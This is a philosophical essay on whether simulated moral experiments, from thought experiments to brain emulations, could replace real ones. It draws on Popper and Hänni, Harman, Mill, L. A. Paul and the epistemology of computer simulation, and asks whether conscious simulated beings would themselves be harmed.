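# Whether simulated moral experiments can replace real ones, and the moral status of simulated conscious agents

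## The question and the terms it uses

A moral experiment is an action that someone takes at least partly to test a moral belief, and after which they revise that belief, if only by becoming slightly more or less confident in it. The act being tested may turn out to be wrong, and it may have harmed someone else. Engineers and doctors often try things out in a simulation first, which raises the question of whether people could learn the same moral lesson from a sufficiently accurate simulation without the harm. If the simulation contained a conscious being, would harming that being matter any less than harming a person outside it?

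*Moral Experiments* (Popper and Hänni, 2023), a draft paper in favour of taking more moral risks of this kind, begins with an example. Alice asks a friend how she looks in an unflattering new dress. He usually lies in these situations, because lying seems morally better to him, but this time he tells the truth. He expects Alice to be a little hurt, thank him and change into something else. She does exactly that, yet he may come away thinking that he ought to tell the truth more often. The case becomes a proper experiment if he told the truth to test the hypothesis that honesty here would leave him feeling he had done a small wrong. When the feeling does not come, he becomes less confident in the hypothesis.

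One might object that the friend's prediction about his own feelings did fail, and that this is an empirical matter like any other. Popper and Hänni note this objection in a footnote but don't pursue it. It is related to an old doubt about whether observation can test moral claims at all, which Gilbert Harman raised in 1977 and a Pomona College lecturer explains in notes on his argument. Harman thought that explaining why a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber requires assuming that there really is a proton, while explaining why an onlooker who sees hoodlums burning a cat judges it wrong requires only assumptions about the onlooker's psychology. Others, such as Held, have been more hopeful. In *The Validity of Moral Theories*, Held argues that people can test moral theories against "moral experience", much as scientists test theirs against empirical experience. Popper and Hänni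 share this hope, and take it as a premise that intuitions are data about morality, though messy and possibly biased.

The dispute affects what a simulation must contain. If Harman is right, the friend has learned about his own moral sensibility, and a simulation would only have to cause the same reaction in him. If intuitions respond to something beyond the person who has them, the simulation must also contain whatever they respond to.

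Most real cases are less clear-cut than the dress example. Someone who gives blunt criticism may find that the recipient is more upset than he expected and that his own view of bluntness has changed. He has then run an empirical and a moral experiment at once. Popper and Hänni count these mixed cases as moral experiments.

They also acknowledge that moral experiments risk doing wrong. If there is much to learn about whether an act is wrong, there must be a fair chance that it is, since otherwise the experimenter would already know the answer. They call this kind of wrong "local", meaning that the act is wrong if one ignores the value of what the experimenter learns. Suppose that the friend will die as soon as he has finished advising Alice, and that nobody else will hear of it. The lesson is then worthless, and he clearly should not experiment on her. In the ordinary case, the lesson may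 justify the experiment, but Alice bears much of the harm, so a simulation that might spare her is appealing.

### What the experimenter gains

If the friend gains anything, he gains moral information. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) count something as moral information if and only if a person who gained it ought, as a matter of good reasoning, to change what she believes about some fundamental moral proposition, or how strongly she believes it. They keep the definition loose to avoid taking sides on what moral facts are or how anyone knows them. Experiences, arguments and intuitions can all count.

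The word "ought" matters in the definition because someone can change his mind without learning anything, as when a friend comes to favour honesty because Alice flattered him for it. The word "fundamental" makes the definition too narrow for the dress example, since the proposition that he owes this particular friend the truth about her clothes is hardly fundamental. Moral information is better defined as anything one learns that should change one's beliefs about what is right, wrong, good or bad.

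MacAskill and colleagues also show how to put a value on such information. They take the expected moral worth of the decision one would make with the information and subtract that of the decision one would make without it. In their example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give either to malaria prevention or to campaigns for cage-free hens. She is 99% sure that a cage-free life for a hen has no moral value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. On those numbers, she should fund malaria prevention. But the campaigns reach so many hens that they would do far more good if the 1% view were true, so she should pay up to $3.7 million to learn the truth for certain. If she can only consult the philosophical literature, and thinks it is right 90% of the time, the figure drops to about $2.3 million. At 75% it is roughly $300,000.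 At 70% it is zero, because nothing she could find in the literature would then change her decision.

The example of the foundation and its hens is artificial, but the same calculation applies more generally. It depends on how reliable the information is, regardless of its source, so a simulation as reliable as the real experiment would be worth just as much to the learner, and would be preferable if it hurt nobody. A less reliable simulation could be worthless for a given decision even if it were right well over half the time.

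### Surveys and experiments in living

Philosophers already use the word "experiment" for two other things. One is experimental moral philosophy, the empirical study of moral intuitions, judgments and behaviours (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Experimental Moral Philosophy*). The other is the thought experiment, which researchers in that field rely on heavily (Pölzler and Paulo, 2021, *Thought experiments and experimental ethics*). The best known are the trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A researcher who finds that most of her respondents would divert the trolley has learned what they think, but the finding doesn't show that they are right or that any of them changed their minds.

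For Popper and Hänni, a moral experiment uses the moral problems that come up in life to test moral claims, and they explicitly exclude surveys. A second reason to distinguish moral experiments from surveys, found in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that morality is also a matter of what people notice, do and feel, and questionnaire answers are poor evidence of that. The distinction blurs a little, because a respondent who thinks hard about the trolley problem and changes her view has run a thought experiment on herself, whatever the researcher was measuring.

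The other use is older and closer to the question here. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that as long as people are imperfect there should be "different experiments of living", and that the worth of different ways of life "should be proved practically", provided that people try them at their own risk and do not injure others.

Popper and Hänni see two differences between Mill's experiments in living and moral experiments. First, an experiment in living mostly answers questions about what suits a person, such as whether people of her sort are happier in a certain profession, while a moral experiment might test whether it is wrong to lie in a certain kind of situation. Second, the central cases of moral experiment put other people at risk from the start. Mill could say that society would easily bear the inconvenience of his experiments because he had in mind conduct that chiefly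 concerns the person who engages in it, and he allowed society to intervene when someone violates an obligation to another. His argument from liberty does not cover the central cases of moral experiment, so Popper and Hänni need a separate argument for them.

The contrast is less sharp on some readings of Mill. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's own life was the model of an experiment in living, and that it tested a conception of the good. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, remarks on how first-personal this makes the idea. A conception of the good is a moral belief in the broad sense, so Mill's life would count as a moral experiment if he lived it partly as a test. Popper and Hänni allow for this, since they say that an experiment in living that shifts someone's moral intuitions contains a moral experiment.

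### The simulation objection and the reply

Late in their discussion of what experiments can teach, Popper and Hänni consider the objection that there is no need to act if one can think about the same case as though it were really happening. They have an easy answer when the thinker is an ordinary human being. She will get some of the consequences wrong and overlook features of the situation that she would have had to notice in reality, and she may give no weight to a consideration that she would have felt keenly if the case were real.

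The objection is much harder to answer if the experimenter has near-unlimited computing power, or access to a machine that could simulate moral situations, because she might then learn little more by acting in the world. Popper and Hänni concede that a perfect computer simulation could plausibly replace a real experiment, though they add that such machines are still very far off. They also reply that the best simulation of a conscious agent might itself be a conscious agent, one that originates in a computer. The experimenter's relationship to that agent might then be the same, in most morally relevant ways, as her relationship to any other. They write that the distinction between simulation and reality "might tend to fade away, at least in the limit".

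In Alice's case, the friend wants to spare her, so he runs a simulation of her and tells the simulated Alice the truth about the dress. If the simulation is good enough to show him what he wants to know, it may also be good enough to be hurt. In that case he has run a moral experiment on somebody else. The reply does not rule out learning from simulations, but it tentatively casts doubt on the idea that we can do so without harming anyone, with a "potentially" or a "might" at nearly every step.

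The reply makes two independent claims, one about information and one about moral status. The information claim is that people could learn from an accurate enough simulation whatever they would have learned from the real action. The status claim is that a conscious agent inside a simulation would matter as much as one outside it in most important respects.

A simulation's accuracy is how closely it reproduces the features of the real case that bear on the question. This does not depend on the moral status of the simulated beings. If conscious simulated beings mattered less than people do, the friend could still learn from a simulated Alice how the real one would take the news, and how he would feel after breaking it. Medical researchers similarly learn about human bodies from mice without first settling what they owe to mice. Even if a simulated person mattered exactly as much as Alice, the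 friend might still learn nothing from the simulation, because the programmers had modelled someone less easily hurt, or because his question was about what twenty years of friendship require and they had left the friendship out. A simulation can be rich in detail, and even contain a conscious being, and still be inaccurate.

The reply also needs a link between the two claims, because the status claim applies only if the simulation contains a conscious agent. Perhaps a machine could reproduce everything Alice says and does without there being anyone who could be hurt. The information claim might then hold, but the status claim would not apply, and the friend would have his lesson without harming anyone. So the reply depends on whether the accuracy that makes a simulation informative also makes the experiment wrong.

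A being is conscious if it has experiences. It has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others must take its interests into account. David Chalmers argues in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds, that moral status requires consciousness. On his view, a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing, would have no moral status. He does not think moral status requires emotion, so his "Vulcans", who are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor distress, have it in full. He also argues that simulated beings can in principle matter in roughly the way humans do, which is close to the status claim.

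Substrate independence is the view that consciousness can arise in different materials, such as silicon or nerve cells, if they are organised in the right way. It allows for conscious simulations but does not imply that any particular program is conscious. Chalmers believes that AI systems can be conscious, but he lists the impossibility of conscious simulated beings as one possible reason why most humanlike minds are not simulated. He holds that nobody can know whether such beings are impossible.

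### Learner, subject and affected party

A moral experiment has three roles: the learner, who draws the moral lesson; the subject, who performs the act; and the affected party, to whom the subject does it. In the dress case, the friend is both learner and subject, and Alice is the affected party. In one of Mill's experiments, a single person more or less fills all three roles, which is why he could permit them so readily. The learner need not be present. Popper and Hänni regard moral experiments as a public good partly because other people can learn from an experiment they took no part in.

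A simulation may replace any of the three. Simulation here means any process that someone sets up to reproduce the relevant behaviour of another system, whether in imagination, in virtual reality or in a computer model. A simulated agent is one whose states and behaviour come from a computer model, whether or not it is conscious. Four cases differ in which roles humans still fill.

| Case | Learner | Subject | Affected party |
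|---|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | The person thinking | The same person, as she imagines herself acting | Imagined |
| Virtual reality | The human subject, the researcher, or both | A human being | A computer-generated figure |
| Model with simulated participants | The researcher | A simulated agent | A figure in a description or a model |
| Brain emulation | Someone outside, the emulated person, or both | An emulated person | An emulated person |

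The only real person in a thought experiment is the thinker. This makes it safe, but the imagined people can do only what the thinker supposes they would do. In virtual reality, a human subject wearing a headset does act, and their hesitation and discomfort may be real even if the victim is only a computer-generated image. Chalmers reserves the term "virtual reality" for environments that are immersive, interactive and computer-generated, so an ordinary video game on a desktop screen presents a virtual world but is not virtual reality.

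Simulated participants replace the human subjects of an experiment. A researcher might give the dress problem to a computer model and ask it to respond as various people would. She can learn from the answers only if they resemble what those people would have done or felt, and if she can tell that they do. The researcher may be the only one in the experiment with a moral belief to revise.

A brain emulation is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the functioning of a particular brain. The friend could emulate Alice, himself, or both; Popper and Hänni mention in passing "a version of myself that I am simulating" as the one who deals with the simulated agent. If he emulates himself, the emulated friend is the one who speaks and then waits for the feeling of guilt, so the friend outside has to learn from him as he might from anyone else who had been through it. If emulated people are conscious,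 a subject can also be an affected party. Running the scene a thousand times to see how often the emulated friend regrets his honesty would then hurt both him and a simulated Alice each time.

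## Which moral information a simulation could supply

Ben has promised to help his friend Clara move house on Saturday. A food bank then asks him to drive a van that day, and he thinks he would do more good there. He has always believed that a promise binds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good. Now he is less sure, and he decides to test the belief by breaking his promise to Clara. He could learn at least five things by doing so, and to learn each of them from a simulation instead, he would need one with different contents.

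The most obvious moral information a simulation could supply is what the act causes. Clara might find another helper within the hour, hurt her back on a wardrobe, or stop asking Ben for favours. To predict which, a simulation has to reproduce how Clara behaves, whom else she can call and what the wardrobe weighs. It also has to get the effects of her disappointment right, but a program could in principle do that without anyone in it being disappointed.

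Ben could also learn what people choose, starting with himself. When Saturday comes, he may find that he can't go through with it, or he may invent an illness because he doesn't want to tell Clara his reason. If he has to hide the reason, he may start to doubt that it was a good one. To supply this information, a simulation has to reproduce how someone decides in the moment, which can differ from how he expects to decide. It would not need consciousness for this either, as long as it reproduced the choices accurately. But choices, like survey answers, are better evidence about the chooser than about morality.

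Another kind of moral information is how the act seems to Ben afterwards. He may feel guilty, or be surprised that he doesn't. Popper and Hänni regard moral intuitions as the most important feedback from a moral experiment. If Ben is the learner, he supplies the intuitions himself, and the simulation only needs a Clara convincing enough to provoke them. If a simulated Ben reacts instead, the programmers must also reproduce his moral sensibility, and the machine might then produce Ben's verdict without feeling anything.

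A program with no experiences could predict that Clara would say she felt let down, and even how long she would be upset, but it would not feel let down itself. If knowing what an act feels like to those affected means knowing the experience firsthand, somebody has to have the experience.

Finally, Ben might notice a consideration he had overlooked. Popper and Hänni give the example of someone who has only attended to justice and comes to see that mercy matters. Ben had been comparing a morning's work for Clara with a morning's work for the food bank. He might discover that Clara hates asking for help, and that his promise had spared her from asking anyone else. A simulation can show him this only if it includes Clara's dislike of asking. Its makers could include that without making anything conscious, but they might have left it out for the same reason Ben did.

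So only the knowledge of what the act feels like clearly requires a conscious being. This matters for Popper and Hänni's reply to the simulation objection, because Ben could get most of what he wants from a machine that isn't conscious. The exception is if no machine can reproduce Clara's behaviour in enough detail without being conscious.

### Why experience might teach more than thought

Ben could try imagining the whole thing first, but Popper and Hänni give several reasons to think he would learn less that way. One is that he can stop. Someone imagining a trolley case can always think about something else instead of choosing whether to divert the trolley, and the five people on the track don't die if she does, so she is under less pressure to reach the right answer. Failing to think through an imaginary case may be a moral failing of a sort, but it is usually a much smaller one than failing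 to think through a real case.

A wrong answer to a thought experiment also has few consequences. Someone might like to see herself as a person who would never divert the trolley, but in a real case, acting that way would mean four extra deaths. Ben may similarly enjoy the idea that he puts hungry strangers before a friend's furniture, at least until Clara is on the phone. Popper and Hänni agree that people should commit to thinking honestly about imagined cases, but doubt that they always can.

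Their most interesting reason is that people tend to imagine cases that fit neatly into the moral concepts they already have. Before someone can learn how to trade one consideration off against another, she has to recognize the right considerations, and a case she has made up is unlikely to teach her that. Popper and Hänni think this may be especially hard to learn from thought alone. They suggest that one real case might be enough, because people often pick up a new concept from very few examples.

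A thought experiment can leave out everything except the features that seem to matter, which helps in weighing one value against another, while a real case is better at showing that some other feature also mattered. Klampfer (2018), however, in *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics*, thinks that the disappointing record of thought experiments in recent moral philosophy undermines our trust in the method.

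A computer simulation escapes some of these problems. An imagined case stops when Ben loses interest in it, but a program keeps running and may produce a consequence he would have preferred not to think about. He still has to judge that consequence, though, and he can be as lazy about judging it as he is about anything he imagines.

How much is at stake in a wrong answer depends on who is answering. Ben risks nothing by letting down a Clara who isn't there. An emulated Ben who takes his surroundings to be real would feel the same pressure the real Ben would feel on Saturday morning. He couldn't stop the program, and he would expect to lose a friend if he let Clara down.

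Whether a simulation can supply moral concepts depends on how the programmers built it. If they gave Clara one number for "disappointment" and another for "trust", Ben can learn how those numbers change, but he will not find out that something else was at stake. An emulation of her brain would not depend on the programmers' list of morally relevant features. It would include her reluctance to ask for help even if nobody had thought of it, although Ben would still have to notice it.

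Popper and Hänni also discuss the problem of shared flaws in real moral experiments, which is worse in simulations. If ten experiments share a flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of ten experiments with independent flaws. If the programmers made a simulated Clara too forgiving, a thousand runs in which Ben breaks his promise to her would all have that flaw.

However, simulations may supply moral information that experience cannot. Popper and Hänni admit that it is hard to get good intuitions about acts that affect the far future, since the relevant experience may not be available until then. An accurate model could show people those effects while they still had time to change course. It could also test a practice followed by many people over many years. Robert Owen, who ran the mill village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century, presented the village as an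 experiment, and Schliesser argues that Owen meant to test his principles more than the villagers. Owen still needed real villagers, and taught them the principles from an early age. An accurate model would be a much better way to learn what happens to a village in which people break promises whenever doing so does slightly more good.

### When the learner knows

If Ben knows that Clara is simulated and believes that she isn't conscious, he will think he has let nobody down. He may still feel a twinge of guilt, as people do when they are rude to characters in games. But if he feels nothing, he can't tell whether that is because breaking the promise was fine, which the simulation was supposed to test, or because he thinks Clara isn't conscious.

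A researcher could avoid this by not telling him. That would restore the pressure to get the answer right, but it would require deceiving Ben, and it would not help someone who wants to run the simulation to learn from it himself. Ben could also believe that the simulated Clara is conscious. He would then have a reason to take her seriously, but he would be experimenting on someone he thinks he can hurt.

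His knowledge reduces the value of the other kinds of information much less. A forecast that Clara will hurt her back is just as useful when he knows it is a forecast. The same goes for the discovery that she hates asking for help, because once he has seen that this matters, he can ask whether it is true of the real Clara.

### Updating without running the experiment

Popper and Hänni consider an objection that would make both real and simulated experiments look unnecessary. They describe someone torn between a version of utilitarianism that gives some weight to animals and one that counts only humans. He can take a class in which he butchers and cooks a chicken, and he knows it will convince him of one view or the other. If he can picture the class clearly enough to say which experience would change his mind, and in which direction, it seems that he could often change his mind now, without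 butchering the chicken.

The objection has little force when the learner is missing a fact about the world. Ben may know exactly how he would react if Clara hurt her back, but not whether she will. The objection is more worrying when he already knows all the relevant facts about what would happen and is unsure only about their moral significance, because he then seems to have nothing to learn from the experiment.

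Popper and Hänni reply with an example from physics. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for differences in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, and found none. Popper and Hänni think that someone who could compare the alternatives clearly enough might have accepted special relativity from the observations people already had. But the experiment made it much easier to see, by giving physicists a result they couldn't make sense of. In ethics too, an experiment may show someone which possibilities he ought to have been taking seriously. He can then treat the result as evidence for choosing between them, even though he never had them clearly in mind beforehand.

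This is a good defence of experiments, but it doesn't obviously favour real ones over simulated ones. If breaking the promise is valuable because it gets Ben to see something he could have worked out, a simulation might get him to see it too, because running a program is a way of working out what follows from what one has already specified.

A simulation written by a physicist in 1886 would probably have included the ether and returned the result everyone expected. A simulated Clara whose programmers share Ben's assumptions about friendship would have the same defect. But Ben's own reaction could still surprise him, because the programmers did not write it. So a simulation with a real learner is better able to overturn a moral assumption than one in which the model also produces the learner's verdict.

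### Can anyone test a moral principle against the world?

All of this assumes that Ben's reaction is evidence of something, which is what Harman's doubt about moral observation, mentioned earlier, is about. In *Ethics and observation*, he begins with tests of moral principles that seem to work. One principle is that one should always choose five people alive and one dead over one alive and five dead. A doctor who can save either five accident victims or a sixth who needs all her resources should save the five, which seems to confirm the principle. But in a second case, five patients each need an organ, and a healthy man in Room 306 has the right tissue type. The doctor surely must not kill him for his organs, so the principle fails.

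Harman points out that these tests compare the principle with our feelings about imagined examples. Physicists do something similar in thought experiments, but they can also test their principles by observing the world. Harman doubts that anyone can test moral principles that way, because an onlooker's moral sensibility would explain her judgment even if she saw the doctor kill the man in Room 306.

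Harman distinguishes moral principles such as "You ought to keep your promises" from arithmetic. Nobody checks "5 + 7 = 12" by looking at numbers, but he argues that observation supports it indirectly, because scientists need arithmetic to explain what they observe. They never seem to need a purely moral assumption for that purpose.

If he is right, a real broken promise has no special authority over a simulated one that provokes the same reaction in Ben.

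Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. His test, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the dispute, is that if an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have obtained even if the assumption had been false. He argued, for example, that Hitler would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved, so his depravity is relevant to explaining what he did. His depravity can then also help explain our beliefs about him. PhilPapers' *Moral Explanations* lists "I believe that Hitler was morally depraved because he was morally depraved" among the kinds of moral explanation that people offer.

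Harman could say that Hitler's beliefs and desires fully explain his actions, and that "depraved" is our word for those beliefs and desires. Similarly, when children set fire to a cat because it is wrong, he thinks their belief that it is wrong explains the act. *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* describes Sturgeon as holding that nonmoral properties constitute moral ones, although moral properties cannot be reduced to them. Sturgeon could therefore reply that Hitler's depravity consists in facts about his psychology and does not compete with them as an explanation. The article also notes that Sturgeon's test has known problems, so the test can't settle the matter alone.

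Suppose, however, that Sturgeon is right about ordinary life. Ben breaks his promise, Clara is hurt, and he feels that he has done wrong. If the act had not been wrong, it would have been because something else was different. Perhaps Clara would not have minded, and then Ben would not have felt guilty, so his feeling passes the test. Now suppose Clara is replaced by an unconscious simulation that behaves exactly as she would. Nobody is hurt, so at least that part of the wrong is missing, but Ben sees the same face and feels the same guilt. His reaction no longer depends on whether he has hurt anyone, so it fails the test.

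Ben may still learn something from the simulation, just as people learn about real aeroplanes from flight simulators. If the programmers have made the simulated Clara behave as the real Clara does when she is hurt, Ben's guilt may be a good guide to how wrong it would be to let the real Clara down. But to rely on his guilt, Ben has to trust that the programmers got her behaviour right, which he doesn't need to do in the real case.

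### How much depends on metaethics

Thought experiments raise the same difficulty. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, argues that they can support or refute ethical claims only if we make some metaethical assumptions, such as that we justify moral beliefs by bringing our judgments and principles into balance. Popper and Hänni want their argument to work on many metaethical views, and they sketch how experience could be informative on several of them. Simulations are more informative on some of these views than on others.

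Some philosophers believe in moral perception, the idea that we perceive moral facts much as we perceive other facts. Popper and Hänni's example is a soldier who sees people die around him and perceives something about the value of life. If he must witness a real death to perceive this, an unconscious simulation can't give him that perception, since nothing in it dies. But Popper and Hänni also suggest, following Sarah McGrath, that someone might learn a truth through experience even if the truth doesn't depend on experience, as children learn arithmetic on their fingers. A drawing of a triangle can teach geometry even though its lines are crooked. If moral experience works like that, a convincing depiction of a death could be enough.

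Intuitionists treat intuitions as a major source of moral knowledge, and most versions of the view are more favorable to simulations. If an intuition is an intellectual impression that something is right or wrong, a detailed simulated case might prompt new impressions as readily as a real one. If emotions track the moral truth, as some intuitionists hold, the simulated case also has to evoke the same emotions in the learner as the real one would.

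Thick concepts, such as courage and cruelty, both describe and evaluate. Popper and Hänni imagine someone who thinks her boss is behaving immorally and interrupts him in a meeting to say so. Afterwards she may be much better able to tell whether she was being brave or arrogant, even if she had predicted every consequence. It is hard to see how she could learn this from a simulation if she knew it was one. Interrupting a boss who can't fire her takes no courage, so she would have no courage to recognise. Ben has the same problem if he wants to know whether breaking the promise would be disloyal, because he cannot be disloyal to a program that isn't anybody's friend. An emulated Ben who believes his situation is real could do better, since he would be taking what he thought was a risk.

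Antirealists deny that there are moral facts independent of us. Popper and Hänni suggest that an antirealist could treat a moral experiment as a way to find out what he cares about, by noticing what he cares about in particular situations. A simulation is very well suited to this if he responds to it as he would to the real thing. If he knows that Clara is simulated, he may only find out how much he cares about simulations.

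On any of these views, the programmers cannot simply add the answer to the model. The article *Sind Gedankenexperimente in der praktischen Philosophie besonders?* (Are thought experiments in practical philosophy special?) argues that ethical thought experiments often depend on evaluating a scenario correctly, whereas others usually depend on describing one correctly. According to the article, little follows from this difference except that a thought experiment may not assume that different moral principles hold. The same restriction seems to apply to computer simulations. A programmer can double the force of gravity and find out how tall the trees grow, but if she writes a line that makes promise-breaking permissible, she changes the program's output without learning anything about the morality of breaking promises.

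### Mill's life as an experiment

A pragmatist would say Ben should judge his belief by what happens when he acts on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, John Dewey thought we test value judgments by acting on them and seeing whether they solve our problems with acceptable side-effects. A simulation could forecast whether a judgment would pass this test, at least for problems the modellers understand.

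It is harder to see how a forecast could replace the kind of experiment that Elizabeth Anderson found in Mill's life. Mill's father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* describes how, at twenty, Mill had a "mental crisis". He asked himself whether he would be happy if everything he was working for came about, and realised that he wouldn't be. According to Schliesser, Anderson's 1991 article treats the crisis as evidence against Bentham's conception of the good, because Bentham's theories offered no remedy for it. On her reading, a conception of the good has to give the person a way of understanding himself that he finds compelling and that explains both why he broke down and how he recovered.

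The decisive step was a thought experiment in which Mill imagined his aims achieved and noticed that he didn't care. A stranger who imagined the same thing would have learned little, because it affected Mill this way only after he had lived by those aims for years.

Mill's upbringing may have been a poor test of Bentham's doctrine, because overwork could have caused his crisis. His father had him studying intensely from early childhood and made him responsible for educating his siblings. A simulation could in principle separate the effects of the doctrine from those of the workload by running Mill's youth again with the same doctrine and shorter hours. But an emulated Mill would have to live through it, and if emulated people are conscious, he might break down as well. Anderson's test depends on what the person himself finds compelling, so the emulated Mill would have to apply it, and everyone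 else would have to rely on his report.

### Knowledge of what it feels like

Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary suggests that a person's testimony can't convey everything about an experience. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis replied that Mary gains no new fact, only abilities, such as imagining and recognising red.

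The example has the same moral use whichever view of physical facts is right, because on both views Mary could not have got from more descriptions what she gets by looking. Ben would be in Mary's position if he had a complete forecast of Clara's behaviour but had never been let down by anyone. Even on Lewis's view, the ability to imagine how Clara feels could help him give her disappointment its proper weight.

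But Ben, like nearly everyone, has been let down before. He only needs to learn that Clara's disappointment would be like his own when his brother forgot his graduation, and he could learn that from an unconscious model. The difficulty is serious only for experiences unlike any the learner has had.

L. A. Paul discusses experiences of that sort in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could only have learned by having an experience of that kind. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about or who she takes herself to be. Having a first child may be both. Paul argues that people can't decide whether to have such an experience in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and assigning a value to it, because they don't know what one of the outcomes would be like. Asking people who have had the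 experience doesn't fully help either. In Paul's best-known example, someone's friends have all become vampires and tell her that it is wonderful, but that she can't understand this until she becomes one.

Personal transformation is also a problem for simulated experiments. Suppose Ben puts an emulation of himself through twenty years of parenthood, and the emulated Ben reports that nothing else matters nearly as much. The emulated Ben may have discovered something, or parenthood may simply have changed his values, as flattery might have. Ben has to judge which happened using his current values, which the experiment was meant to test.

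Experience seems most likely to reveal a moral fact directly in the case of pain. Someone who burns her hand can tell that the pain is bad just by attending to it, without inferring this from a theory, and it is difficult to believe that she could be mistaken. If that is right, feeling pain gives knowledge of its badness, and a being that had never felt anything would lack the best evidence for one moral truth. One needn't be a hedonist to accept this. *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered* (Feldblyum 2024) defines classic hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only intrinsically good thing, which is a much stronger claim than that pain is bad.

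A sceptic will say that she notices only how badly she wants the pain to stop, and that wanting it to stop is not the same as knowing it is bad. Even if the argument works, it shows only that pain is bad for the person who has it. It does not show how much somebody else's pain should count, or whether sparing Clara some pain is worth more than keeping the food bank open. Ben's experiment was about that kind of question.

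If only a simulated subject has the experience, his report can't give Ben that experience, but it can tell him a good deal about it. An emulated Ben has all the real Ben's memories up to the moment of copying, so he can say that breaking the promise felt worse than lying to their mother but better than crashing her car. Few ordinary witnesses could be so precise. Ben could also accept the emulated Ben's verdict that the act was wrong, though this may look like an uncomfortable sort of moral deference. Popper and Hänni discuss the same worry about learning from other people's moral experiments. They compare such learning to asking an animal psychologist whether it is all right to leave a dog alone in the house, and add that the learner might be using someone else's experience to form his own intuitions rather than deferring.

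A simulation's report of an experience might be useful even if nobody had the experience. If an unconscious simulation of Clara matched her in everything she says and does, it would say, if asked, that it felt humiliated when Ben didn't turn up. That would be false, because the simulation feels nothing, but it could still tell Ben how the real Clara would feel.

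## When a simulation counts as evidence about the world

Ben could rely on a simulated Clara's report of humiliation only if he had some reason to think the real Clara would feel the same way. Philosophers of science ask a similar question about computer models of atoms, storms and markets. Some think an experiment on the real thing is better evidence than a simulation, at least when other things are equal, and others think it depends on the case. Their arguments also apply to moral experiments, though imperfectly.

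A pendulum shows the basic problem. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, describe how to simulate one. If the pendulum has length L and hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, its motion follows the equation

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A computer can trace the swing by pretending that the pendulum's acceleration stays constant for a very short time, Δt. If someone releases the pendulum from rest at its greatest angle, θmax, then after that time it will be at roughly

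θ(Δt) = θmax − ½(g/L) sin θmax (Δt)²

The computer then repeats the calculation from the new position. The acceleration actually changes a little during each step, so errors build up, but a programmer can estimate them by halving Δt and seeing how much the final answer changes.

This check is part of what modellers call verification. It shows that the computer has solved the equation, but not that the equation describes a real pendulum. This equation leaves out air resistance, so the simulated pendulum would swing forever. To find the mistake, someone has to observe that real pendulums slow down. Modellers use the term "validation" for comparing a model with its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives a broad definition of simulation that includes the procedures that justify inferences about the target.

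Validation is harder when nobody can observe what the model is supposed to reveal. *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation* (Roush, 2017) discusses proteins, chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Some fold too fast for experimenters to follow the atoms through the intermediate shapes. Simulators can calculate those shapes, but they must guess some of the forces. They then compare the model with what experimenters can measure, such as the final shape and how quickly the protein reaches it. If the model gets these right, the best explanation may be that it has the forces right too, and then the intermediate shapes are probably right as well.

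Ben could check a simulated Clara in the same way, by seeing whether it reacts as she did when her sister cancelled a holiday, or calls the same person she called when her car broke down. If it does, he has some reason to trust it about things he can't observe, such as a disappointment she would never mention. The inference is weaker than for proteins, because the same physical laws govern every fold, while Clara might react to a broken promise from Ben quite differently from how she reacted to anything in her past.

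Validating the moral lesson is harder still. Ben could simulate cases whose answers he already knows, such as breaking a promise out of laziness or breaking one to save a drowning child, and see whether his reactions are correct. But he is trying to decide whether a promise binds when breaking it would do *somewhat* more good, and both possible answers imply the same verdicts in those cases, so passing these tests would not help him choose between them. Cases where the two answers imply different verdicts would be a better test, but he would already need to know which answer was right to check his reactions.

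### Whether the material matters

One popular argument for experiments is that they use the same materials as the world. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, points out that the traders in an economics laboratory are real people, while a model represents traders with mathematics. She thinks this makes it easier to justify conclusions about people outside the laboratory. According to Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Francesco Guala similarly thinks that experiments correspond to their targets in a deep, material way, and simulations only in an abstract, formal way. On this view, if Ben wants to know about letting friends down, he should prefer Clara to a program because she is a friend.

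Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, replies that a computer is a material thing too, so running a simulation is a material experiment in a straightforward sense. But Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert, in *Computer simulations as experiments*, argue that explaining why a simulation is informative about something else requires looking at what it represents, not at the physical machine. This seems right, since a chip that runs a simulated Clara is no more like Clara than one that runs a spreadsheet.

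Parker's other question, how much it matters that the stand-in and the target share a material, is more important for Ben. According to Roush, Parker points out that a good weather simulation may be better evidence than any physical model researchers could build, even though the physical model's materials would be more like those of the weather.

Roush defends experiments, but agrees that shared material isn't what makes them better. A ball and a tyre may both be rubber and still behave very differently. Roush also imagines aliens made of a different material who have lived among humans for generations and have never behaved in a way unusual for a human. Behavioural experiments on a random group that included some of these aliens would still be informative about humans.

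Ben could hire an actor to play Clara and break a promise to her. The actor is made of the same material as Clara, but a well-validated program would probably be a much better guide to how Clara would react. Whether the program feels anything is a separate question, and material might still matter to that.

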